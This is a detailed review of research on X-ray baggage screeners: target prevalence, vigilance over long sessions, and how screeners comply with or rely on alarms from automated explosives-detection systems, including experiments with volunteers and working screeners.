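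According to experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, rare targets are harder both to find and to identify. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and reach the target later. Once they have looked at it, they are slower to identify it and less likely to report it. Crowded images have a similar effect. In experiments with overlapping objects, more overlap led to more failures to find the target and more failures to identify it. Transparent objects, like those in an X-ray image, took especially long to identify, because people had to work out which parts belonged together.

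These findings complicate the idea that rare targets only make people demand more evidence before raising an alarm. A screener who stops searching early misses more targets but also raises fewer false alarms, because they have looked at fewer suspicious objects. Their overall hit and false alarm rates look much like those of a screener who searches every bag fully but demands more evidence. A stable sensitivity score is therefore weak evidence that someone has searched thoroughly.

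An alarm frame is most useful when a screener would otherwise fail to look at a target, because it draws the eye there. Screeners can still benefit from this after practice. In an early eye-tracking study that Donnelly and colleagues describe, practice made people better at identifying targets, partly because they had learned the particular images, but no more likely to look at them. A frame is less certain to help screeners recognize what they are looking at. It may prompt them to inspect the area for longer or make them more willing to report a target, but they cannot learn from it what explosives look like.

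Suppose a screener misses 40 of 100 targets, 15 without looking at them and 25 after looking. The screener recognised 60 of the 85 targets they looked at, or 71%. If a machine framed 86% of targets, it would draw the screener's eye to about 13 of the 15 overlooked ones, and at the same rate of recognition the screener would report 9 of those. The hit rate would rise from 60% to 69%. The screener would have looked at 29 of the 31 targets still missed. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the frames don't reduce the search elsewhere. To raise the hit rate much further, the frames would also have to change how the screener judges the targets they look at.

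### Performance over a long session

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long period. Concern about long screening sessions goes back to a 1948 study described in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015). Radar operators watched a hand move around a dial and reported its occasional jumps. After about 10–15 minutes they began to miss more jumps, and short breaks restored their performance.

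A jump of the clock hand lasts only a moment. In the 42 vigilance studies that a later meta-analysis combined, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so an observer whose attention lapsed briefly could miss a signal and have no chance to look again. An X-ray image usually stays on the screen until the screener decides. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* gives this as one reason why readers of mammograms mostly improved during a session instead of declining, as the radar research would have predicted.

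*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes a 2007 laboratory study in which working screeners inspected simulated bags for four hours. From the first hour to the fourth, their hit rate, false alarm rate and response times all fell, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. This suggests that they became less willing to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from harmless objects. However, the study reported only hourly averages, so it is of little use for judging a 20-minute limit.

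In Buser's own experiment, which she published with Sterchi and Schwaninger in 2020, 71 screeners from a European airport twice took a 60-minute test divided into three 20-minute blocks, with three to five weeks between sessions. One group had a 10-minute break after each block, in line with EU law, while the other worked straight through. In one session, half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other, one in eight did. The screeners had up to 12 seconds for each image. After each target image, the software showed whether they had answered correctly, but it gave no feedback on harmless bags. Every five minutes it moved everyone on to a new set of images, so that Buser could compare fast and slow workers on the same bags.

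Detection did not decline in either group. Sensitivity, measured by d_a, rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second and then held steady. Screeners also worked faster as the hour went on. Breaks made no measurable difference to detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

The screeners' threshold for reporting a target did change between the first block and the second. When one bag in eight contained a target, they became less willing to report one, and their false alarm rate fell. When half the bags contained a target, they became more willing. Neither threshold changed measurably in the last 20 minutes. Buser had told the screeners the prevalence beforehand, yet the full effect appeared only after they had experienced it. A screener who moves from ordinary images to images with an alarm may therefore keep a threshold that suits the ordinary images,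 even if a supervisor has explained the difference in prevalence.

The experiment could have missed a drop of a few percentage points in the hit rate, because each screener was shown only about a dozen scored targets per 20-minute block at the lower prevalence. It also provides only indirect evidence that prevalence leaves sensitivity unchanged. The simple measure d′ was higher when targets were rare, and Buser finds it implausible that screeners became both faster and better with fewer targets to find. She therefore preferred d_a, but she estimated its spread ratio, 0.65, from the difference between the two prevalence conditions, so the similar d_a values in those conditions are partly a product of the calculation. However, the estimate is close to those from other methods.

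Airport studies provide better evidence about vigilance at realistic prevalence. Buser and her colleagues published a four-month study in 2023 in which 22 screeners worked in a remote room, away from the noise of the checkpoint, for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their 1,170 sessions covered about 250,000 images, including more than 6,000 with projected threats. The screeners' hit rate for projected threats held steady over time at a low or average pace, which accounted for 85% of the images, but fell at a high pace. At every pace, screeners became quicker and sent fewer bags to secondary search as the session went on.

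A 2016 Australian study found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by about 2 percentage points, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. In those sessions, the decline began after 10 minutes.

Neither field study could measure how often screeners wrongly reported a harmless bag, so the lower hit rate could reflect a stricter threshold for reporting threats or poorer detection. Buser favours a theory that screeners under pressure save effort by changing how readily they respond. Some hits in these tests may also come from spotting a fake image. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of projected threat images contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene.

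The more serious problem with the European field study is that its screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. The average session lasted 35 minutes, and the people still working after 50 minutes were probably those who felt most alert. Their steady hit rate is therefore weak evidence of how well screeners would perform if an airport required everyone to continue for an hour.

### The 20-minute limit

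These studies give little reason to think that detection fails after 20 minutes. Buser, citing an airport security expert, believes the EU's 20-minute limit probably came from vigilance research on other tasks. When Speed and colleagues wrote, American screeners worked in 30-minute sessions, and the origin of that limit was also unclear.

Buser suggests that regulators could consider screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Screeners in her field study reported that it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes on average, and they considered about 32 minutes ideal. This evidence gives reasonable support for letting screeners in a quiet remote room choose longer sessions, but not for requiring 40 minutes beside a queue of passengers.

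Limiting screeners' pace might protect detection better than limiting their time on task, since both field studies found a decline only when screeners worked fast. In the European study, differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in hits, while time, pace and the other measured conditions together explained less than 2%.

### When only images with an alarm reach the screen

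In the thousand-bag example, 114 images raise an alarm and 14% of those contain a target, close to the one in eight in Buser's low-prevalence sessions. At least in terms of prevalence, her results are therefore a better guide to image on alarm only than to ordinary screening. However, the harmless bags that screeners see under image on alarm only have all triggered a false alarm, and hers were not selected that way.

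The screener's pace would depend on how the airport assigned the work. Suppose each lane produces five images a minute. A screener who searches every image from one lane sees 100 in 20 minutes, two of which contain a target. If the screener sees only the images from that lane that trigger an alarm, about 11 arrive in 20 minutes, or one every 105 seconds. If the airport sends the alarms from nine lanes to one screener, the screener again sees about 100 images in 20 minutes, but 14 of them contain a target.

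Research on prevalence gives reason for optimism about both versions. When targets are more frequent, screeners should be more willing to report them and should search longer before giving up, and the frame shows them where to start. With one lane, they would also have plenty of time for each image, and the field studies found that hit rates stayed steady at a low pace. On this view, screeners should find more of the targets that the machine marks and keep doing so throughout a session.

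Vigilance research supports a more pessimistic prediction for the single lane. Long waits between images make the job more like watching a dial, and according to underload theory, monotony lets attention drift. Each image would stay on screen until the screener responded, so a lapse might cause a delay more often than a miss. Nine lanes would remove the waits but could bring back the fast pace at which hit rates fell. A limit on continuous screening would then need to account for both the number of images and the time spent waiting.

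The prevalence effect could also make screeners miss targets in part of an image. Suppose one of the example's 16 images with both an alarm and a target is a miscue, with the target outside the frame. Then 13% of the images have a target inside the frame, but fewer than 1% have one outside it. If screeners adjust to the odds in each part of the image, as Mitroff's players seemed to adjust to each type of item, they will inspect the frames carefully and neglect the rest. They will also have little reason to look further, because the framed object already explains why the bag is on the screen.

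The frame may attract screeners' eyes more strongly when it is right more often. In colour-search experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, people guided their eyes by colour when most objects of that colour were targets, but much less when most were harmless. Frames that are wrong six times in seven might likewise attract less attention, although screeners have to respond to them as part of the job.

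None of these studies compares screeners who search every image with screeners who see only the images that trigger an alarm, over a realistic session. A 2019 experiment that Buser cites came closer than most, since students screened simulated bags for an hour with and without an automated aid. It found no difference between three break schedules, but results from students on a simplified task are a weak basis for predicting how trained screeners would perform. Speed and colleagues planned a two-hour test of about 240 American screeners, with machine-drawn boxes on some of the images. Screeners were to judge bags both with and without boxes, so the design could not test what happens when they see only the bags the machine flags. A direct comparison would need to count misses inside and outside the boxes separately, because the overall hit rate could rise even as screeners searched the rest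 of the bag less well.

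## Laboratory experiments with non-professional participants

Counting the targets that screeners miss inside and outside an alarm frame requires far more targets than a checkpoint supplies. At a prevalence of 1.5%, a screener judging five images a minute would need about 22 hours to see 100 targets, and if the machine had a hit rate of 86%, only 14 of them would have no alarm. If half the images contain a target, seeing 100 targets takes 40 minutes. Psychologists have therefore run most of their controlled experiments at high prevalence, with students and other volunteers who have never screened a bag and will judge hundreds of images for course credit or a few euros.

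These experiments usually simulate the machine. The experimenter decides beforehand which images will carry an alarm, and so knows the machine's hit rate and false alarm rate exactly. Volunteers can also judge comparable images without the machine, which allows a comparison of performance with and without it that checkpoint records lack.

An alarm is more likely to be true when targets are common, though. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave volunteers an aid that flagged 97% of the bags with a gun or knife and 27% of the harmless ones. Half the bags contained a target, so 78% of the aid's alarms were true. At 1.5% prevalence, about 5% would be true. Volunteers in such an experiment learn to believe alarms that screeners would learn to doubt, so the results probably understate how readily screeners dismiss alarms at work.

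These experiments probably understate ordinary misses too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work.

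Some experimenters use fewer targets to get closer to real conditions. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people without medical training searched 200 mammograms, of which 12 contained a cancer that the researchers had added (a prevalence of 6%). Each person's hit rate therefore depends on only 12 images.

Volunteers also begin with little skill at recognising targets, the skill that improved with practice in McCarley, Kramer and colleagues' *Visual skills in airport-security screening*. An aid may therefore help them more than it would help a screener who already recognises a knife from an odd angle.

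### Aided volunteers against statistical benchmarks

Suppose a volunteer working alone judges 80% of bags correctly and an aid judges 93% correctly. Half the bags contain a target, and the volunteer and the aid are each as accurate on target bags as on harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, simple rules for using the aid give the following results.

| How the volunteer uses the aid | Bags judged correctly | d′ |
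|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 1.7 |
| Defers to it on a random half of the bags | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| Always defers to it | 93% | 3.0 |
| Weighs its verdict ideally against the image | 94% | 3.1 |

An ideal volunteer would overrule an alarm only when the image is at least 13 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from one with a target. Images that clear are uncommon for someone who is right 80% of the time, so weighing the image and the alarm ideally is only about one percentage point more accurate than simply obeying the system. The larger loss in accuracy comes from deferring to the system too seldom.

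Bartlett and McCarley had already found that people don't benefit from an aid as much as they could. With Boskemper, they measured this shortfall on X-ray images in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022). Participants judged whether colour images of bags contained a knife, alone and with an aid that was 93% reliable and displayed its output as text. Across three experiments, they varied when the output appeared relative to the image, how certain the target was, and how often it occurred.

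The results were similar in all three. The least efficient of the statistical models that Boskemper and colleagues compared came closest to participants' performance. It assumes that a person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%. Performance was far lower than in earlier experiments with an abstract signal detection task. In the invented example above, a volunteer at this level gets half the available gain, performing better than they would without the aid but worse than the aid would alone.

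A volunteer who took every verdict into account, but gave it only about a fifth of the weight it deserved, would also judge 86.5% of the example's bags correctly, so a good fit to this model doesn't mean that people mentally toss a coin. Telling people how reliable the aid is might help someone who consistently underrates it, but would do less for someone who follows it on one bag and ignores it on the next for no reason.

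The benchmark also weights a miss and a needless search equally. At a checkpoint, where targets are rare, always deferring to the aid would still catch more targets than following it only some of the time, but most of the extra searches would be needless. The knife experiments are good evidence that people underuse a strong aid's advice, but they are a weak basis for deciding how much of that advice screeners should follow.

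People benefit less from an unreliable aid. In Liechty's dissertation, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (2019), 60 participants looked for knives in images of bags shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. Aids that were 90% reliable improved their sensitivity, but aids that were 60% reliable did not. This is roughly what we would expect if participants used the aids sensibly, because an aid that is wrong four times in ten can add little. However, even three seconds is a short time to search a crowded bag, and participants with more time might have needed either aid less.

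### Age, time pressure and expectation

Older adults may underuse automated aids more than young adults do. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) tested 45 young and 45 elderly adults on simulated luggage screening. Some worked alone, and others had an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 25%. The aid improved sensitivity only among the young participants, which suggests that the older ones underused its recommendations. The same team again reported an interaction between age and automation in *Age and automation interact to influence performance* (2006). According to Liechty's summary of the later experiment, participants whose aid indicated a location were more sensitive to targets than those whose aid indicated only whether a target was present.

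These experiments give an airport little reason to treat its older staff differently. The 99 working screeners whose results appear in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) were aged 25 to 63, with an average age of about 41. Few would count as elderly, and all had the training that the volunteers in the experiments lacked.

Rieger and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving some of their 45 volunteers five seconds per bag and the rest ten. Each image was visible for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. The volunteer then had to uncover it with the mouse through a window about a sixteenth the size of the image, which let the researchers record how much of each bag the volunteer examined. In one half of the session, an aid labelled the whole image "threat" or "no threat" without marking a location.

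Volunteers with ten seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those with five. Most of the extra errors were misses. Sensitivity, averaged over the aided and unaided halves, was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, while the aid's was 2.59. The hurried volunteers were therefore clearly worse than the aid and the others slightly better, so the hurried ones had good reason to follow it more than the others did, but they didn't. Rice and colleagues had earlier found that extreme time pressure made people depend more on an aid, and Rieger and colleagues suggest that their own five-second limit was too mild to have this effect.

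The aid did not help overall. Volunteers judged 88.3% of bags correctly without it and 86.3% with it. Judging from the averages, they found about 90% of targets either way, but their false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 17% with the aid. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between conditions. Volunteers were more willing to report a target with the aid, and they appear to have accepted some of its false alarms without finding more targets through its correct ones.

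The aid also shortened the search. Volunteers always uncovered more of a harmless bag than of one with a target, because they could stop once they found the target. The aid narrowed this gap from 22 to 18 percentage points of the image, because volunteers stopped searching harmless bags sooner. One aided volunteer never uncovered any part of a harmless bag. This is unusually direct evidence that people look less when they already have a machine's result, even if they don't follow it closely.

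The experiment is much weaker evidence about omission errors. The aid missed only two targets per volunteer, both near the end of a block of 60 images, which is too few to show how many targets volunteers missed because of the shorter search. The analysis of the area searched also combined harmless bags that the aid had cleared with those on which it had raised a false alarm. The experimenters built all their images from 32 bags, which they rotated and showed with and without the target, so volunteers may have learned to recognize some of the bags.

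Rieger and colleagues also put 70% of the targets in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds to search, volunteers were no more accurate for targets in that quarter than for targets elsewhere. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate there. They also found those targets after uncovering 26% of the image, compared with 30% for the others. When time is short, people search first where they expect a target and are more likely to miss targets elsewhere.

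An alarm frame creates a similar expectation, but it moves from one image to the next, whereas the volunteers had two blocks to learn which quarter was favoured. If the effects are alike, a hurried screener will probably neglect the area outside the frame more than an unhurried one, which would be another reason to limit pace.

### False alarms or misses

Making a machine raise alarms more readily reduces misses but increases false alarms, so it matters which error harms the user more. According to Meyer, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

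Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 undergraduates in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while also checking a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, rather than screening baggage. The gauge went out of its permitted range on half the trials, and the student had to report this failure as quickly as possible.

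One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 48 of the 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms in one of these groups and all missed failures in the other. The experimenters told students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time after a true alarm |
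|---|---|---|---|
| None | No alarms | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds, on matching trials without an alarm |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms did more damage on both measures, but they didn't make the students ignore true alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, for an overall compliance of about 67%, although only 56% of the alarms were true. The false alarms slowed the students, who apparently checked the gauge before they answered. Such a cry-wolf effect would delay a screener by a second or so on an image that stays on the screen, which is far less dangerous than dismissing the alarm.

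The aid's misses did not reduce compliance with its alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, and accepted all the true ones. As theory predicts, they relied less on its silence, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Knowing what to expect helped them. The aid also missed four failures in five, so they had constant practice at finding them, whereas screeners using a good EDSCB get almost none.

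Unexpectedly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely ignore the gauge and attend to the joystick whenever the aid was silent. Yet their average tracking error during silent periods was 243, compared with 131 or less for students who had a perfect aid or no aid. Students with the miss-prone aid averaged 182, but with about eight students per group, this did not differ reliably from 243.

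Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The frequent spoken alarms may have broken the students' concentration. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have lowered trust in the aid as a whole. Or students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. This last explanation deserves more weight than Dixon and colleagues give it. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so a student in a silent moment could expect an alarm within seconds and had good reason to look early, even without distrusting the silence. A screener cannot look early, because the image and its frame arrive together.

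Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, had volunteers screen simulated baggage alone, with a miss-prone aid, or with a false-alarm-prone aid. A points system encouraged them to report targets readily, cautiously or neutrally. Participants with the miss-prone aid were faster to report targets that were present, but accuracy and response times gave no evidence that either kind of aid error was generally more harmful than the other. Participants were also no more inclined to agree with an aid whose bias matched their own.

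False alarms can affect reliance as well as compliance, but there is little evidence that they do so in baggage screening. Whether lower reliance is harmful depends on what else the person has to do. In Dixon's experiment, students' tracking got worse with each extra look at the gauge. A screener who doesn't trust the machine to mark every threat would search unmarked bags more carefully, as on-screen alarm resolution requires. This would slow the queue and perhaps reduce the screener's concentration, but it might improve detection.

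### Marks in the wrong place

Most of the aids above gave a verdict on the whole image. A frame around a suspicious area also directs the screener to a particular place, which may be the wrong one. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan tested this in 2005 with students who searched greyscale X-ray images for knives while an aid marked suspicious areas. According to a summary of the experiment in a 2025 paper by Huegli and colleagues, correct marks helped the students, especially when the aid was more reliable. When the aid marked something harmless and the knife was elsewhere, the students missed most of the knives.

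This result is much more worrying than a small loss of accuracy averaged over all images, because a student who ignored the mark could have searched for the knife as usual. The harm done by the marks depends on how many of the same knives students would miss without them, because an aid may make mistakes on images that people also find difficult.

Goh's own work also gives reasons to keep the marks. In Goh's dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (2005), participants saw either a green circle around a possible target or a green border around the whole image. They relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border, even though a circle risks attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one place and neglects the rest. In a second session without an aid, those who had used one did better than those who never had, particularly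 if they had used the more reliable circle.

Eye movements offered a possible explanation. Participants with the circle had spent longer inspecting the target, and may have learned to recognise it better. Correct marks can therefore help beginners learn to recognise knives, as well as guide their search. The result is less reassuring about experienced screeners, because they have less to learn from the marks and could lose more skill if they stop practising.

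Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, because detection software also marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Huegli and colleagues cite studies by Alberdi (2004) and Kunar (2017) in which marks helped readers when they located a cancer correctly but helped less when they were misplaced. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) in which people inspected mainly the marked areas, which suggests that viewers may never look at a target outside them.

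A person can also look at an unmarked target and let it pass. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes searching incompletely from requiring stronger evidence before acting on features that the software has not marked. Without the software, a radiologist might recall a patient because of a moderately suspicious feature. With it, the same radiologist may wait to see whether the software marks the feature, and decide against a recall if it doesn't.

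Marks can cut a search short even when the reader doesn't trust them. Radiologists tend to want an explanation for every mark, so false marks take time and attention away from the rest of the image. In the mammography case study that Alberdi and colleagues draw on, computer support led to extra errors even among readers who said they mistrusted it. It helped some readers with some cases and harmed others, which an average over all readers and cases can easily hide. Alberdi and colleagues therefore reject complacency as the explanation for these effects and doubt that training people to be less complacent would address every cause.

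If incomplete searches cause many of the misses, people should miss fewer targets when they search before seeing the marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing marks with the mammogram to showing them only after participants had searched it. Searching first reduced misses overall and did not increase false alarms. This fits with early marks narrowing the search, but searching first may also help because people spend longer on each image.

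Stopping after examining the marked object can be reasonable when knives are rare. A hypothetical aid might mark the wrong place in 10% of images with a knife and mark something in 20% of harmless images. If half of 1,000 images contain a knife, the aid produces 50 miscues and 100 ordinary false alarms. When the marked object turns out to be harmless, the chance of a knife elsewhere in the image is therefore one in three, and the person should keep searching. If only 1.5% of the images contain a knife, the aid produces one or two miscues and 197 ordinary false alarms, so the chance is less than one in a hundred.

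When targets are common, students have a strong reason to search beyond a harmless marked object, but in Goh's experiment they still missed most of the knives when the frame marked something else. Experience at a checkpoint gives screeners much less reason to keep searching, though their training and instructions tell them to. Huegli and colleagues found that working screeners also missed more knives when the frame was in the wrong place.

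## Experiments with working screeners

Training affects what people recognise in an X-ray image more than their general search ability. Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, found that professional screeners inspected X-ray images better than students did but were no better at a traditional laboratory search task. A screener who knows what a detonator looks like can check some of a machine's alarms against that knowledge, which most students cannot do. Students' responses to alarms may therefore not predict how screeners respond.

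Four papers published between 2018 and 2025 describe experiments in which working screeners judged images of bags with the help of an EDSCB. The explosive targets were either complete bombs, which have components that trained screeners know well, or bare explosive.

### Who makes the final decision

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared on-screen alarm resolution and automated decision with having no EDSCB. The machine was a single-view system, which gives only one flat picture of each bag. The screeners came from two international airports and differed in years of experience and familiarity with automated aids.

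Experienced screeners detected bombs well without help, so the machine improved only their detection of bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both kinds of target substantially better. Automated decision led to better detection than on-screen resolution, with a slightly higher false alarm rate that Hättenschwiler and colleagues considered acceptable for an airport.

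Sterchi's thesis, which includes the same experiments, is less favourable to on-screen resolution. It reports that only inexperienced screeners found more bombs with the machine's help under on-screen resolution, and that detection of bare explosives improved only when screeners could not overrule an alarm. The two accounts agree if the improvement with bare explosives in the 2018 summary came from automated decision. On-screen resolution would then not have helped screeners detect the targets they find hardest to recognise. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) supports this reading, because it describes a large cry-wolf effect for bare explosives in the 2018 results.

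Automated decision has a built-in advantage in such a comparison because nobody can dismiss a true alarm. The finding that screeners who could overrule the machine apparently got no benefit from it in detecting bare explosives is more informative. The comparison between new and experienced staff is harder to interpret, since the groups' different familiarity with automation could explain part of the result.

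### Three machines with different error rates

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports the CASRA experiment that supplied the error rates for the earlier theoretical examples. Hügli (also spelled Huegli) and colleagues tested 122 screeners. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether the large cry-wolf effect found in 2018 would also appear with multi-view machines, which are more common at airports. The researchers also wanted to see whether a machine with fewer false alarms would lead to better results.

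Screeners looked for guns, knives, bombs and bare explosives in two-view images and resolved the alarms on screen. The state-of-the-art machine had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The other two had hit rates of 60% and 21%, both with a false alarm rate of 5%.

Screeners found most bombs even with little help from a machine. According to CASRA, the joint hit rate for bombs was between 79% and 88% in all three conditions, including the one where the machine marked about a fifth of them. Even if screeners accepted every true alarm in that condition, they must have found at least 73% of the bombs the machine left unmarked.

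Screeners were less confident about bare explosives and found fewer of them unaided, so the two more sensitive machines improved detection considerably. But with the state-of-the-art machine, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms for them. The machine alone would have caught 86% of these targets, while the screeners and machine together cannot have caught more than about 57%, even if the screeners found everything the machine missed.

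Compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true (the PPV). Screeners complied with 48% of alarms from the machine with a PPV of 0.5, and with 28% and 32% of alarms from the two machines with a PPV of 0.3. Part of this rise would occur even if screeners did not adjust their behaviour to the PPV. For example, a screener who accepts 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, whatever the PPV, would comply with 28% of alarms at a PPV of 0.3 and 40% at a PPV of 0.5.

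Overall compliance can therefore rise even if the screener's trust and judgement stay the same. A better test of the cry-wolf effect is whether screeners accept fewer true alarms on the same kind of target when false alarms are more common. CASRA reports that screeners ignored true alarms "especially" when using the machine with the 20% false alarm rate, which suggests that some of the effect was real.

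Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019) suggest in *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, a conference abstract about their experiment, that screeners matched probabilities, particularly with difficult targets. Pure matching at a PPV of 0.3 would mean accepting 30% of true alarms. Screeners accepted about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so they must also have used information from the image. They may still have matched probabilities when the image gave them no useful information.

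Dismissing alarms also limited false alarms. The joint false alarm rate was about the same with all three machines and only slightly higher than without one, because screeners cleared most of the false alarms from the state-of-the-art machine. Airports that resolve alarms on screen do so to reduce false alarms, and this worked in the experiment, but screeners also cleared true alarms.

Hügli and colleagues recommend describing a machine by its sensitivity and PPV instead of its accuracy. In their experiment, the machine that missed four out of five explosives classified 88% of images correctly, compared with 81% for the state-of-the-art machine.

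### Bombs inside electronic devices

Trained screeners find bombs easily only when they can see the components. In 2022, Huegli and colleagues made detection harder by building every bomb, gun and knife into an electronic device. They wanted to know whether an airport with an explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) could let passengers leave electronics in their bags, and who should then resolve the alarms.

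The researchers recruited 100 screeners at one airport and analysed the results of 98, because two had accidentally received the same identification number. One group judged electronics in separate trays without the machine, a second judged the trays with the machine's frames, and a third had the frames but judged electronics inside bags. The screeners in both groups with the machine knew its error rates and practised on 56 images with feedback.

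Each screener then judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, and the machine framed 12 of them. It also framed 34 images without any target. Its hit rate was 75%, its false alarm rate about 9%, and its positive predictive value (PPV) 0.26 (12 out of 46).

The paper gives two figures for the machine's accuracy, 90% and 83%. The counts support 90%, since the machine was right about 346 of the 384 images (12 of the 16 with a bomb and 334 of the 368 without one). The 83% figure is the average of its 75% success rate on images with a bomb and its 91% success rate on images without one, as if half of the images contained a bomb.

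The two groups that had the machine reported the following shares of images as containing a target.

| Image | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless, no alarm | 9% | 3% |

Screeners ignored 42% of true alarms when the electronics were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. They also missed 60% and 82%, respectively, of the bombs that the machine missed. These figures give joint hit rates of about 54% and 39%, compared with 75% for the machine alone.

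Screeners who had frames still found more bombs in trays than those who had no machine. It is unknown whether frames helped with bags, because no group judged electronics inside bags without frames.

Huegli and colleagues attribute most misses of unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the machine, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, so miss rates of 60% and 82% amount to about 2.4 and 3.3 missed bombs per screener. Experts placed the frames by hand, so the screeners in a group presumably all judged the same four. If those four images were unusually difficult, testing more people would not have corrected the result.

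The false alarms are also evidence against over-reliance in the tray group. Its members wrongly reported 9% of the 302 harmless images without a frame, or about 27, and 13% of the 34 with a frame, or about 4. Their overall false alarm rate was nearly double that of the group without a machine, so most of the increase must have come from images without a frame. If the tray group had taken the absence of a frame as reassurance, they should have reported fewer of those images than the unaided group did, but they seem to have reported more.

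Many of the tray group's misses were therefore probably bombs that nobody would have recognised. Over-reliance is more plausible in the bag group, whose members reported only 3% of unmarked harmless images. But there was no unaided group for comparison, so the 82% does not measure how many bombs the machine caused them to miss.

The screeners who judged bags reported fewer of the bombs and fewer of the harmless images than those who judged trays. But they found slightly more of the knives, so they were not more reluctant to report every kind of target. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ for images with a frame is about 1.3 for both trays and bags. For images without a frame, it is about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags. By this measure, the crowded bags mainly made screeners less willing to report a bomb and hardly affected their ability to tell bombs from harmless objects.

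The adjusted measure d_a leads to a different conclusion. With the spread ratio of about 0.6 that Sterchi favours, it falls from 1.1 to 0.9 for images with a frame and from 0.7 to 0.3 for images without one. If d_a is the better measure, as Sterchi's results indicate, crowded bags also made bombs harder to recognise, particularly when no frame drew attention to them. An airport could try to change a screener's threshold with a new instruction, but that would not make hidden bombs easier to see.

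### Which alarms screeners dismissed

Screeners in the 2022 experiment were about four to six times as likely to accept a true alarm as a false one. They accepted 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones with trays, and 46% and 8% with bags. Their judgement added information, since a bomb was present in 26% of all images with an alarm but in 61–67% of those where they accepted the alarm.

When the screeners dismissed an alarm, the image contained a bomb about one time in seven if the electronics were in trays, and about one time in six if they were in bags. In the experiment as a whole, one image in 24 contained a bomb. Dismissing such alarms would make sense only if missing a bomb were no more than about five or six times as bad as a needless search.

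The idea that screeners match their compliance to the PPV only partly fits these figures. Across true and false alarms, compliance works out at about 25% with trays, almost exactly the PPV of 0.26. With bags it was only about 18%, although the machine and its PPV were the same, so the difficulty of the images must have mattered as well.

Huegli and colleagues describe the result as a moderate cry-wolf effect. This seems reasonable, though the term implies that earlier false alarms caused the dismissals. Every screener with a machine got the same number of false alarms, so the experiment could not test whether screeners would have accepted more true alarms if there had been fewer false ones. In some cases, the screener may simply have looked at the framed device, seen nothing that resembled a bomb, and cleared it.

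The EDSCB made no difference to how many guns and knives screeners found, but no image with a gun or knife had a frame. The experiment therefore contained no miscues, and a screener who noticed this could safely stop looking for weapons whenever a frame appeared.

### Alarms on the wrong object

In 2025, Huegli and colleagues examined miscues by testing 112 screeners at one airport. They analysed 99, after excluding six with incomplete results and seven with unusually low detection rates. Excluding the weakest performers is common in experiments, but it may make the published hit rates slightly higher than an airport would get from its full staff.

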